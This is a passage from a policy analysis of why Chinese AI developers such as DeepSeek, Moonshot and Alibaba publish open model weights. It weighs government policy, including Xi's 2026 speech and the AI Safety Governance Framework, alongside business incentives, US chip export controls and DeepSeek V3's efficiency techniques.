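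Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the first version of the framework, from September 2024, needed replacing after only a year partly because lightweight open-source models had made it easier for people to enter the field, which brought new risks. The new version's governance measures cover open-source and supply-chain security. Supply-chain security matters because a flaw in a widely reused model or piece of code can spread to every product built on it. These risks are not limited to the most powerful models.

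The Framework has over 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including kill switches, activity logs, watermarks and the ability to restore an earlier version. Most of these depend on the developer running the model, so they do little about downloaded copies. Geopolitechs mentions no advice against publishing weights, so the Framework appears to leave this tension unresolved.

The Framework covers a wide range of dangers, including misuse, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The 2024 version had already included this last scenario. The Framework sorts the dangers into "inherent" risks (such as flaws in a model), risks from its application, and "secondary" risks to society. Xi used some of these terms ten months later.

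### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in 2026. His speech there, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, is his fullest public statement on AI so far. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), has one sentence on open source, under the first of its four points. That sentence describes a "rare, historic opportunity" to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Sheehan warns that "openness" in Chinese official language often refers to trade and investment. The sentence contains no target and no promise that the best Chinese models will stay open.

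Second, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own safety above that of others, which Sheehan reads as indirect criticism of the United States.

This passage is about as old as the open-source line, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss that line as boilerplate and treat this passage as news. Sheehan traces the phrase about human control to ethical norms that a government advisory committee wrote in 2021, and the phrase reappeared in the 2023 Initiative. The 15th Five-Year Plan had already promised monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and aisafetychina traces that list to remarks Xi made in April 2025 to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body.

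The end of the speech was less familiar. Xi quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", and said that with AI advancing at "staggering speed" governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Sheehan's more literal translation, the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures. Sheehan takes the old saying as a hint that Xi was describing the current plan and would change it if the technology changed, though he says he may be reading too much into it. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. In January Xi had used the phrase about future technologies in general.

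What he meant by it is uncertain. In Chinese documents from the 2010s, calls for "controllable" technology usually meant that the state should control its own supply of hardware and software. More recently, officials have applied the language of control to malfunctioning industrial machinery and to AI that escapes human direction. According to Sheehan, China's first technical guide to generative AI emergencies dealt mainly with harmful content. Arcesati doubts that the speech reflects concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended.

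Graylin and Paul Triolo attended the same conference in Shanghai but came back with conflicting impressions. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" as security and control of information, and he found that developers gave little priority to loss of control. Triolo calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Both accounts may be accurate, since a leader can raise a subject before his regulators have done much about it. Sheehan expects Xi's wording to help Chinese researchers who are trying to win support for work on loss of control. Xi said nothing about limiting how capable AI systems may become.

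### How firm is the commitment?

Four analysts who wrote about the speech agree that Xi wasn't withdrawing support for open source, but they differ on how firm that support is.

Sheehan thinks Xi restated the existing position and that observers shouldn't change their views much in either direction. He does find the line's brevity suggestive. Open models are China's best advertisement abroad, and Xi aimed much of the speech at foreign governments, so Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to publishing them. His inference is reasonable, but the brevity is weak evidence, since Chinese leaders often repeat a standard phrase when they have nothing new to announce.

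Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet settled the balance between openness and security. He connects the speech to a formula Xi used in 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. The national rules on generative AI also emphasize both equally. This history supports his view that the second point deserves as much attention as the first. It is less useful for predicting what officials will do, because they could cite the same formula to approve a release or to block one.

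Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes a more definite forecast. She writes in DigiChina's forum that China isn't ready to give up open source, but that the speech will probably lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), which she also wrote, adds that the controls could cover the distribution of weights. The speech doesn't mention rules on releases, so she is inferring them from its general call for regulation. Schaefer also argues that Xi ranks stability and long-term development above a sprint to build the most advanced model. If she is right, Beijing could support open source without treating AI as a race to the frontier.

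Kristy Loke, a research fellow who contributed to the Asia Society's accounts, sees the strongest commitment to openness. She argues that it runs through all four of Xi's points and that Chinese policy had been moving towards it since 2018, when US sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE persuaded Beijing that it needed its own core technology as well as links to researchers abroad. She expects regulators to ban clear misuse and continue with testing and disclosure rules, and she sees little incentive for a blanket ban on open models. Her reading fits the long record of official support, but she defines openness so broadly, as sharing know-how, infrastructure and resources, that she calls the future of open-weight releases "almost beside the point". A government could be open in that sense and still stop companies from publishing their best models. Openness is also not obviously central to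 Xi's second point, which is almost entirely about control.

The draft export catalogue of October 2026 is consistent with all four views. It fits Schaefer's best, because she had forecast that rules would soon tighten.

### What openness does abroad

Chinese officials present open models to developing countries as something they can own. A government that relies on a closed American model can lose access if the company or Washington cuts it off, which can't happen with a Chinese model it has downloaded and runs itself. The AI Plus opinions call AI an "international public good" and link open-source technology with helping poorer countries build their own abilities. Xi told the conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

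He said China would, over five years, provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries, help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, and set up cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Sheehan reads the Chinese text as 5,000 people rather than 5,000 courses, which would make the training programme rather small. He also expects less follow-through than on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, because the economy has slowed and the government has less money to spend.

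The conference also marked the start of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. According to Graylin, the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is meant to help members with skills and infrastructure, though Thome notes that little is known yet about how it will work.

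Graylin sets out two ways of understanding WAICO. It may be a rival to the United Nations, which had held its first dialogue of all members on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks earlier, and a way for China to set standards before the UN agrees on anything. Or it may complement the UN, whose secretary-general attended the launch and has proposed a fund with much the same purposes. Graylin thinks the first view is right about Beijing's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. Given China's patchy record with technology organisations, Schaefer doubts that WAICO will achieve much until a broader range of countries joins.

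She also describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China can't recall downloaded weights, so that dependence would have to come from other things, such as Chinese cloud services, chips, engineers and the next version of the model. China promises to respect other societies' cultures, but Johanna Costigan of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model from its own government data and minority languages.

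These foreign-policy gains give Beijing a reason to let the releases continue, and a sudden ban would embarrass a government that has just founded an international organisation, WAICO, on the promise of sharing. But most of the countries WAICO is aimed at don't need the largest models. Beijing could keep the weights of its most capable systems in China and still give a ministry in Laos, a founding member, nearly every model it could afford to run.

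## Who decides to release the weights, and for what business reasons?

Beijing's reasons for allowing the releases matter less if companies would publish their models anyway. When a company decides on its own to release a model, we learn about the company's plans, but all we learn about the leadership is that it did not object. We would learn much more from a government instruction, because it would mean that officials had considered the release and wanted it. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's original breakthrough, but its involvement since then is less clear.

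### Company or state?

At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, leaders of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close their weights. According to Graylin and colleagues, they also described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision, not a political one. Executives are unlikely to criticize their government to a visitor at a conference it sponsors, and they did not address whether officials had encouraged anyone to publish weights. The same month, the Financial Times reported that regulators had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) on whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models. Both accounts may be true, since officials can ask for a company's opinion without pressuring it.

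The state's stake in DeepSeek, which Graylin calls partly state-owned, is small. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026 at around 50 billion yuan, with about 20 billion coming from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, notes that people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round, and that Liang's investment lets him keep directing the company. State investors supplied only 2% of the money. They supplied about 27% of the second round, which had raised 105.5 billion yuan by October, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西, citing The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

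Those percentages are shares of the money raised, not of the company. The second-round investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If state investors hold 27% of that vehicle, they own about 4.7% of the company through it, and their first-round money adds perhaps another 0.2%. Nearly all the state money arrived after DeepSeek had published V3, R1 and V4, so it can't explain those releases.

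Chinese officials can influence a company without owning shares in it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang has somewhat settled into the role of national champion, although he told investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk advises against taking that remark literally, since he was probably trying to reassure investors that he would manage their money carefully.

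The government's most important power here is to stop a release. Kotasthane and colleagues think this power would be hard to use at the moment, because Chinese developers had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator by early 2026 and Beijing can coordinate five firms but not seven hundred. The number of developers would be a serious obstacle to stopping every model, but officials would have to contact only perhaps ten companies to stop the most capable ones, so their inaction looks like a choice.

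Officials' choice to allow open-weight releases may not reveal much about their priorities. Webster expects them to step in only when security risks that can't be mitigated outweigh the economic and reputational benefits, and he gives several reasons why the risks may not yet be that high. Identity checks and surveillance make it hard for dissidents in China to reach a large audience, even with a good model. Chinese developers also trail American ones, so officials may expect any extraordinary danger to appear in the United States first, leaving them time to block the next Chinese release.

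### Liang Wenfeng's explanation

In May 2023, before DeepSeek was famous, 暗涌Waves asked Liang why a hedge fund would build language models (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). He answered that the work had no direct connection with finance, so his fund, High-Flyer, had created a separate company for it. High-Flyer paid for everything, so DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy.

In July 2024 the same outlet asked Liang how he would protect a business that gave away its inventions. He replied that staying closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the interview, quotes him calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers get a sense of achievement when others follow their work.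 He also wanted China to contribute original research after decades of relying on other countries' inventions, which is a national ambition but not a government order. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed, Liang said DeepSeek would not, and that it had no plans to raise money in the short term.

DeepSeek has so far kept to what he said about weights, but it has not stayed independent of investors. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) describes the June funding round as reversing a years-long strategy of rejecting outside capital, under growing pressure from ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai.

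Liang's reasons also sound more commercial now. In mid-2026 he talked to investors for nearly four hours, and a record of the meeting leaked. The Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* that Liang said openness helps an AI business succeed and that DeepSeek's strongest models will "most likely" stay open, a weaker commitment than the flat promise of 2024. According to the Hangzhou journalist 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, Liang insisted that the models DeepSeek publishes are the same ones it runs itself, and he called open source the "sweet point" for a company of its size. A larger company might choose differently.

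DeepSeek did not respond when Yicai asked it to confirm the record. Even if the record is accurate, Liang was speaking to potential investors, and in 2024 he was speaking to a public that included future recruits. He probably has both motives, but each time he had a reason to stress the one his listeners would like best.

### Why a company might give its model away

In March 2024, while Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin said that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to release the weights, though laggards might do so to stir things up. Moonshot released Kimi K2's weights sixteen months later, and Yang then described the decision as a mixture of belief and market tactics. He explained that a release doesn't improve the base model but can bring in customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal agent on top of K2. Kotasthane and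 colleagues quote both interviews. The earlier one is more useful as evidence, because Yang had no open release to defend at the time. By his earlier reasoning, Moonshot released the weights because it was behind, and it would have less reason to do so if it took the lead.

A start-up like Moonshot also needs publicity. A strong open model attracts investors and engineers who would otherwise never have heard of the company. Webster notes that other Chinese start-ups saw how much attention DeepSeek got. Open weights also help win the trust of foreign customers, who can keep their data on their own machines.

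Alibaba can release its models for free and make money by renting out computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, argues that open models increase demand for AI and therefore for the computing to train and run it. In February 2026 he contrasted companies like Alibaba and Google, which own everything from data centres to applications, with pure model developers, which struggle to earn money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of this growth to developers building on free Qwen models. That is hard to check, because demand for AI computing was growing quickly everywhere, including at companies with closed models.

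A company that enters the market late also has a motive to undercut its rivals' prices. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on charging for access, and they can't charge as much when customers can get a model that is nearly as good for free. A Chinese developer that enters late has few paying customers abroad, so it loses little revenue when prices fall.

This explains an individual company's decision less well than it seems to. When OpenAI has to cut its prices, all its competitors benefit, including those that publish nothing, so a company profits from its own release only if enough of the customers come to it. Chinese laboratories also learn from one another's public releases, in what the investor Kai-Fu Lee calls a "study group", but a laboratory could do this while keeping its own models closed, as ByteDance largely does with its flagships. Undercutting also hurts other Chinese companies. In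 May 2024 DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for its V2 model, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had cut their own prices.

### Getting paid for a free model

People pay for access to a model they could download because running a large one well is difficult. Liang told investors that outsiders can't easily match DeepSeek's running costs even when they have the weights. He said DeepSeek aims for prices at which a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. He also said he once cut the price of a new model to a quarter of the original. Business customers are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. Since the MIT licence lets them run the models on their own machines for free, ChinaTalk infers that those who pay are buying API access.

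Selling access can be very profitable, excluding the cost of developing the model. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that its service could bring in $562,027 on an average day, with a profit equal to 545% of costs, which implies costs of about $87,000. The revenue was theoretical, because DeepSeek counted free use as if people had paid for it, and the costs didn't include research or training. Liang gave investors a hypothetical 2026 business revenue figure in the hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's second funding round raised nearly $16 billion, so its open models are currently funded far more by investors than by customers.

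Outside hosts take some of the revenue a developer might otherwise earn. An American cloud company can download a Chinese model, run it on better chips and sell access without paying the developer. In the summer of 2026 Moonshot and then Alibaba responded with licences that require the largest hosts to reach an agreement with the developer. A host that agrees to share its revenue becomes a kind of distributor, and the developer earns money from users it doesn't have the servers to reach. How much revenue this will bring in is unknown.

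Chinese AI companies have to earn much of their money abroad. Graylin found that Chinese consumers and businesses pay for AI-generated video but that text models and general assistants earn little in China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Releasing open weights is a cheap way for a little-known company to advertise to foreign developers. The need for foreign revenue also puts companies at odds with parts of the government. A rule that kept their best models in China would cut them off from paying customers abroad, and Graylin reports that start-ups planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the state because state ownership can count against them in other countries.

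### Testing the commercial reading on Alibaba and Meta

An explanation based on business motives can be too flexible, since it can attribute Alibaba's decision to publish a model to selling computing and its decision to keep one closed to selling access. Alibaba did both in 2026, keeping its best Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 models closed before releasing the weights of the stronger Qwen3.8-Max.

Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation for the closed models. Alibaba has more infrastructure than a start-up, so it can serve more users itself, and customers who come for the model may buy other cloud services. That is plausible, but Tsai uses the same cloud business to argue for openness, so an explanation of the reversal has to identify something that changed between the spring and August.

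Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July may have prompted Alibaba to release its weights. Otherwise, Alibaba would have had to sell a closed model against an open one of similar strength. Moonshot's licence also showed how a developer could publish its weights and still charge the largest hosts, and Alibaba soon adopted a similar arrangement. This is an inference from the timing, which also fits a political explanation, because Xi encouraged open source in his speech the day after K3's launch.

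Alibaba's earlier decision to close its best models is better evidence about the state's role. The company closed them in the same year that the new Five-Year Plan promised a stronger open-source ecosystem, and it apparently faced no penalty. The laboratory leaders in Shanghai saw nothing political in the decision. An order from Beijing to publish the best models seems unlikely, because one of China's largest technology companies would have been openly disobeying it.

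Meta also had business reasons to release the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards, although it did not have to work around chip controls or please the Communist Party. Giving away a model cost Meta few sales, because it earns its money from advertising, and made it harder for OpenAI to dominate the market. The technology writer Kevin Xu argued in 2023 that open source could work as "a defensive business lever" that deprives competitors of their advantage. Meta also protected itself from its largest rivals through the Llama 2 licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

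Meta's releases show that a large company can publish strong models for business reasons alone. They don't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek did so, because Meta had another business to pay for its research. In that respect, Meta is much more like Alibaba than a start-up.

In both countries, though, a company's market position seems to predict fairly well whether it releases its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are in the lead and depend on selling access, keep their models closed. ByteDance, which has a hugely popular chatbot, also keeps its flagship models closed. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot released their best models while they were trying to catch up. To the extent that market position explains this pattern, we don't need Beijing's priorities to explain it. But almost every Chinese laboratory is behind the American leaders, so it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from the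 effect of being Chinese. If a Chinese company took a clear lead and still released everything, that would be strong evidence against the commercial explanation.

### Why rising costs could end the practice

Companies that release weights for business reasons may stop if those reasons change. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer points out that larger models cost more to train, so their developers need more revenue and are more tempted to keep them closed. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

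Suppose a company spends that much on a model and replaces it after five months, about as long as DeepSeek V4-Pro lasted before its replacement arrived. The company needs $40 million a month from the model, after running costs, to recover what it spent on training. If outside hosts serve half of the paying users and share none of the proceeds, the company has to recover the full $40 million from the other half. With a $5 million model, it would need only $1 million a month, and the users it lost to other hosts would hardly matter. (These are illustrative figures, and they leave out failed experiments and salaries, which would raise the amount.)

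Patient investors can put off this problem. DeepSeek has raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds, and Liang says he wants only a reasonable profit. The company has also been preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027, though ChinaTalk reports that Liang pushed the plans back after the leak. The STAR Market accepts companies that don't yet make a profit, so listing wouldn't force DeepSeek to close its models, but it would bring in shareholders who may be less patient than its founder.

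Competition may also weaken. Liang told investors that too many Chinese companies were training their own base models and that the number would fall. Kotasthane and colleagues also expect it to fall and argue that the survivors will face less pressure to publish. They expect government restrictions to begin around late 2028, but fewer competitors would make closed models more attractive even if Beijing did nothing. Meinhardt and colleagues had already judged in December 2025 that it was uncertain whether companies could make money from open weights in the long term.

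If companies close their models for commercial reasons, they will probably do so at different times, starting with those that have the most paying customers. They would still have a reason to publish smaller models to advertise the large ones. DeepSeek should be among the last to close, given its founder's control and stated views. If several companies, including DeepSeek, stopped publishing in the same month, a government order would be the more likely explanation.

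## Are the releases a response to US chip controls?

One explanation is that Chinese developers publish their weights mainly because US export controls have left them with too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use their models.

### From scarce chips to open weights

An AI company needs chips mainly to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Kotasthane and colleagues borrow a distinction between training as a stock and inference as a flow. A company can collect chips over several years, run them intensively for a few weeks or months, and end up with a file of weights. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and each additional user adds to it. A mass-market chatbot routinely needs ten to a hundred times as many chips to serve users as to train the model.

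The same chips can often both train and serve models, so the two uses compete. DeepSeek disclosed how it divided its chips during one day in late February 2025, a month after R1 made it famous. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the figures, DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on an average of about 227 machines and a peak of 278, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 1,800 chips on average and 2,200 at the peak, compared with the 2,048 it had used to train V3. When traffic fell at night, it moved some of the machines back to research and training.

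A company that publishes its weights can leave much of the inference to cloud companies, which run the model on their own chips and attract users tired of waiting for the developer's service. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) found that use of R1 and V3 on outside hosts grew nearly twentyfold in the five months after R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the total fell every month. DeepSeek charged little because it processed requests in very large batches, which takes few chips but makes each user wait. Its service produced about 25 tokens a second and could handle only 64,000 tokens at a time, while some hosts could handle more than 2.5 times as many for the same price. Zhou and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek chose to offer this poor service to keep its chips for research, and let other clouds win users for its models.

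Outsiders also do engineering work that the developer would otherwise have to do or go without. After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) recorded a hundredfold improvement in serving performance within 26 days. Part of that gain probably reflects a slow start, since software for a new design tends to run badly at first. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how engineers got DeepSeek's earlier models to run on a system of 384 linked Huawei chips. Chinese laboratories also learn from one another's releases, and AI Proem's *Part 1* compares them to a single "mega-lab". Laboratories with few chips benefit most from this sharing, because they can skip experiments that rivals have already run.

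A shortage of chips also changes which inventions are worth pursuing. Halving the computation a model needs in effect doubles the number of chips, which is worth more to a company that can't buy any. An efficient model is also cheaper for outsiders to host, so more of them will host it.

Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 chips and needs 12,000 of them to serve all its users, leaving 8,000 for research and training (these numbers are invented). If it publishes its weights and outside hosts handle three-quarters of the load, it needs only 3,000 chips for the rest and has 17,000 for research and training. A training run that would have taken 90 days on 8,000 chips then takes about 42 days on 17,000, if the work divides evenly.

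A laboratory with 60,000 chips and as many users as the smaller one would increase its research chips by 19% by publishing, from 48,000 to 57,000, compared with 113% for the smaller laboratory.

The smaller laboratory could also free up 9,000 chips by staying closed and turning away three-quarters of its users. If it publishes the model instead, those users can keep using it on someone else's chips, and the laboratory keeps its reputation with them and a chance to sell them something later. Chip scarcity makes publishing cheap, because the laboratory loses no revenue when an outside host takes on a customer the laboratory had no chips to serve.

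### How DeepSeek economised on V3

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of a Chinese lab designing a model around restricted chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, a deeper cut than the Congressional Research Service's figures imply. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three main ways of saving computation or memory.

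V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In most layers, a small routing component scores 256 experts and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring ones, plus one that handles every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for each token.

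**Compressed attention memory.** To generate each token (a word or part of one), a language model refers back to all the earlier ones. It saves time by storing two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, but in a long conversation these fill up the chips' memory. V3 compresses them into one much shorter list and reconstructs what it needs from that. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token document therefore takes 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on an H800 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The compression mainly helps with inference, where it lets the same chips serve more people.

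**Low-precision training.** Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which halves the memory those numbers need and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can stretch the scale until the small ones round to almost nothing. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding long sums, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

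DeepSeek also had to cope with slow communication between chips. The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and without a fix the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the chips did both at once, and it limited each token to four machines. It also avoided splitting single calculations across several chips, a common technique that relies on the connections Nvidia had slowed down.

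V3's full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), or a little under two months on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and calculated a cost of $5.576 million. Many people took this to be the cost of developing V3, although DeepSeek had said it left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis points out that a laboratory also has to pay its staff and collect data. It adds that DeepSeek owed its large cluster to the lag in export controls, which did not cover the H800 until 2023.

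These methods show that chip limits influenced how DeepSeek built V3, but they don't explain why it published the weights, since a closed model would have benefited from all of them too. Some of the efficiency would probably have come without the controls, because every developer wants to save money and, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, the French company Mistral had already released a mixture-of-experts model.

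### Chip supply in 2026

By 2026, Chinese companies relied mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and on Nvidia hardware rented abroad. They also used their older chip stocks and some licensed or smuggled Nvidia chips.

Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is weaker. Taking both gaps into account, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much to use in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China.

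Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an Epoch AI analysis from November. They used satellite images to work out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips it had installed. They estimate that Horinger has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

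Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but it has roughly forty times the raw computing power of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, since an H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. Horinger probably serves many customers, though, so no single laboratory can count on having all of it.

Hardware rented abroad adds much more capacity. China had access to the equivalent of about a million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, according to the Russian site ServerNews (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that training the best models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese laboratories used through partners in other countries. In October, ServerNews gave a forecast of 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but the US restricted rented computing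 in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Washington and the American laboratories also acting against smuggled chips and distillation that month.

Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to inference than to training. Inference speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, while training takes more arithmetic and constant coordination between thousands of chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in inference and eight to ten in training. By his calculations, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to finish a training run the size of Kimi K3's, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in five.

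In the leaked investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks these could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current inference, though his estimate of demand leaves out the free chatbot. If domestic chips can take over inference, laboratories have less need for outside hosts. The remaining shortage would be mostly in chips for training, and publishing the weights does much less to relieve that.

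### Is there a shortage of chips for inference?

Kotasthane and colleagues call the shortage of inference chips at Chinese companies a "myth," citing evidence of unused capacity at Chinese cloud providers. They add that older chips can handle ordinary inference well enough. They attribute DeepSeek's decision to stop registering new users in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden rush of users.

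They may be right about January 2025, but DeepSeek had a similar problem fifteen months later, despite having had plenty of time to plan. When it released V4 in April 2026, it warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei's new systems would "ship at scale", according to the South China Morning Post. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* also reports that DeepSeek blamed V4-Pro's limited throughput on a shortage of high-end hardware. Huawei's decision to shelve its foreign sales also suggests a real shortage. China could have idle older chips in some places and still lack systems that can run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters quickly.

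So at least one major developer was short of chips at least some of the time. Showing that the shortage caused the releases is harder. If it did, there should be a pattern to which companies release open-weight models and when they release them.

### Which companies publish?

If scarce chips lead companies to publish, those with more chips should be more closed. Companies outside China with few chips should also publish.

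| Company | Access to chips | Best models | Fits the export-control reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Very large clusters | Closed | Yes |
| Alibaba | China's largest cloud | Closed until August 2026, when it published Qwen3.8-Max | Mostly not |
| DeepSeek | Limited | Open | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Limited, partly rented | Closed at first, open since July 2025 | Partly |
| Meta | Abundant | Open (Llama) | No |
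| Mistral | Limited, without export controls | Some open | Fits scarcity, but not the controls |
| Anthropic | Short in mid-2025 | Closed | No |

ByteDance fits best, because Zhao and colleagues name it among the companies with enormous training clusters. But its popular chatbot also gives it a commercial reason to keep its flagship models closed.

Alibaba's releases are harder to explain as a response to chip controls. Kotasthane and colleagues describe the company as having more chips and cloud infrastructure than anyone else in China, yet it has released more open models than any other company. For years it held back its best models and gave away mostly small ones, as expected of a company with plenty of chips, so its releases could be reconciled with the export-control reading until it published Qwen3.8-Max. Meituan, a delivery company, is also hard to explain this way. It published a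 LongCat model that ranked among the best open ones in late 2025, and it later trained a successor on more than 50,000 domestic chips, according to Cunningham.

The chip-control explanation fits the start-ups better, though Kotasthane and colleagues object that several of them first tried to keep their models closed and charge for access. Moonshot did so in 2024, when it already had fewer chips than Alibaba, so a shortage can hardly have been the only reason it later released open models. It made that change after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

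The closest match outside China is Mistral, which Zhao and colleagues group with DeepSeek as a start-up trying to keep up with companies that can afford far more hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues list Mistral Large 3 among the strongest open models of December 2025. But France is not under US chip controls, so if Mistral releases its models openly because it is short of chips, it is short of them because it lacks the money to buy more. Chinese start-ups would have had that problem even without the controls.

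Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a shortage of computing leads companies to publish their weights. Zhou and colleagues describe the company as short of computing in mid-2025, when Claude 4 Sonnet's output had slowed by 40% since its launch. Anthropic kept its weights closed and signed up for more chips, including over half a million of Amazon's and others rented from Google. A Chinese start-up could not have signed the same contracts so easily. Companies may publish because of shortages that they can't end by spending money, and the US controls create such shortages.

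Meta is stronger counter-evidence because it published Llama with no shortage of chips at all.

### Does openness follow the supply of chips?

The timing of the releases fits the chip-control explanation less well. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800, so a lack of hardware can't have been its main reason for releasing them.

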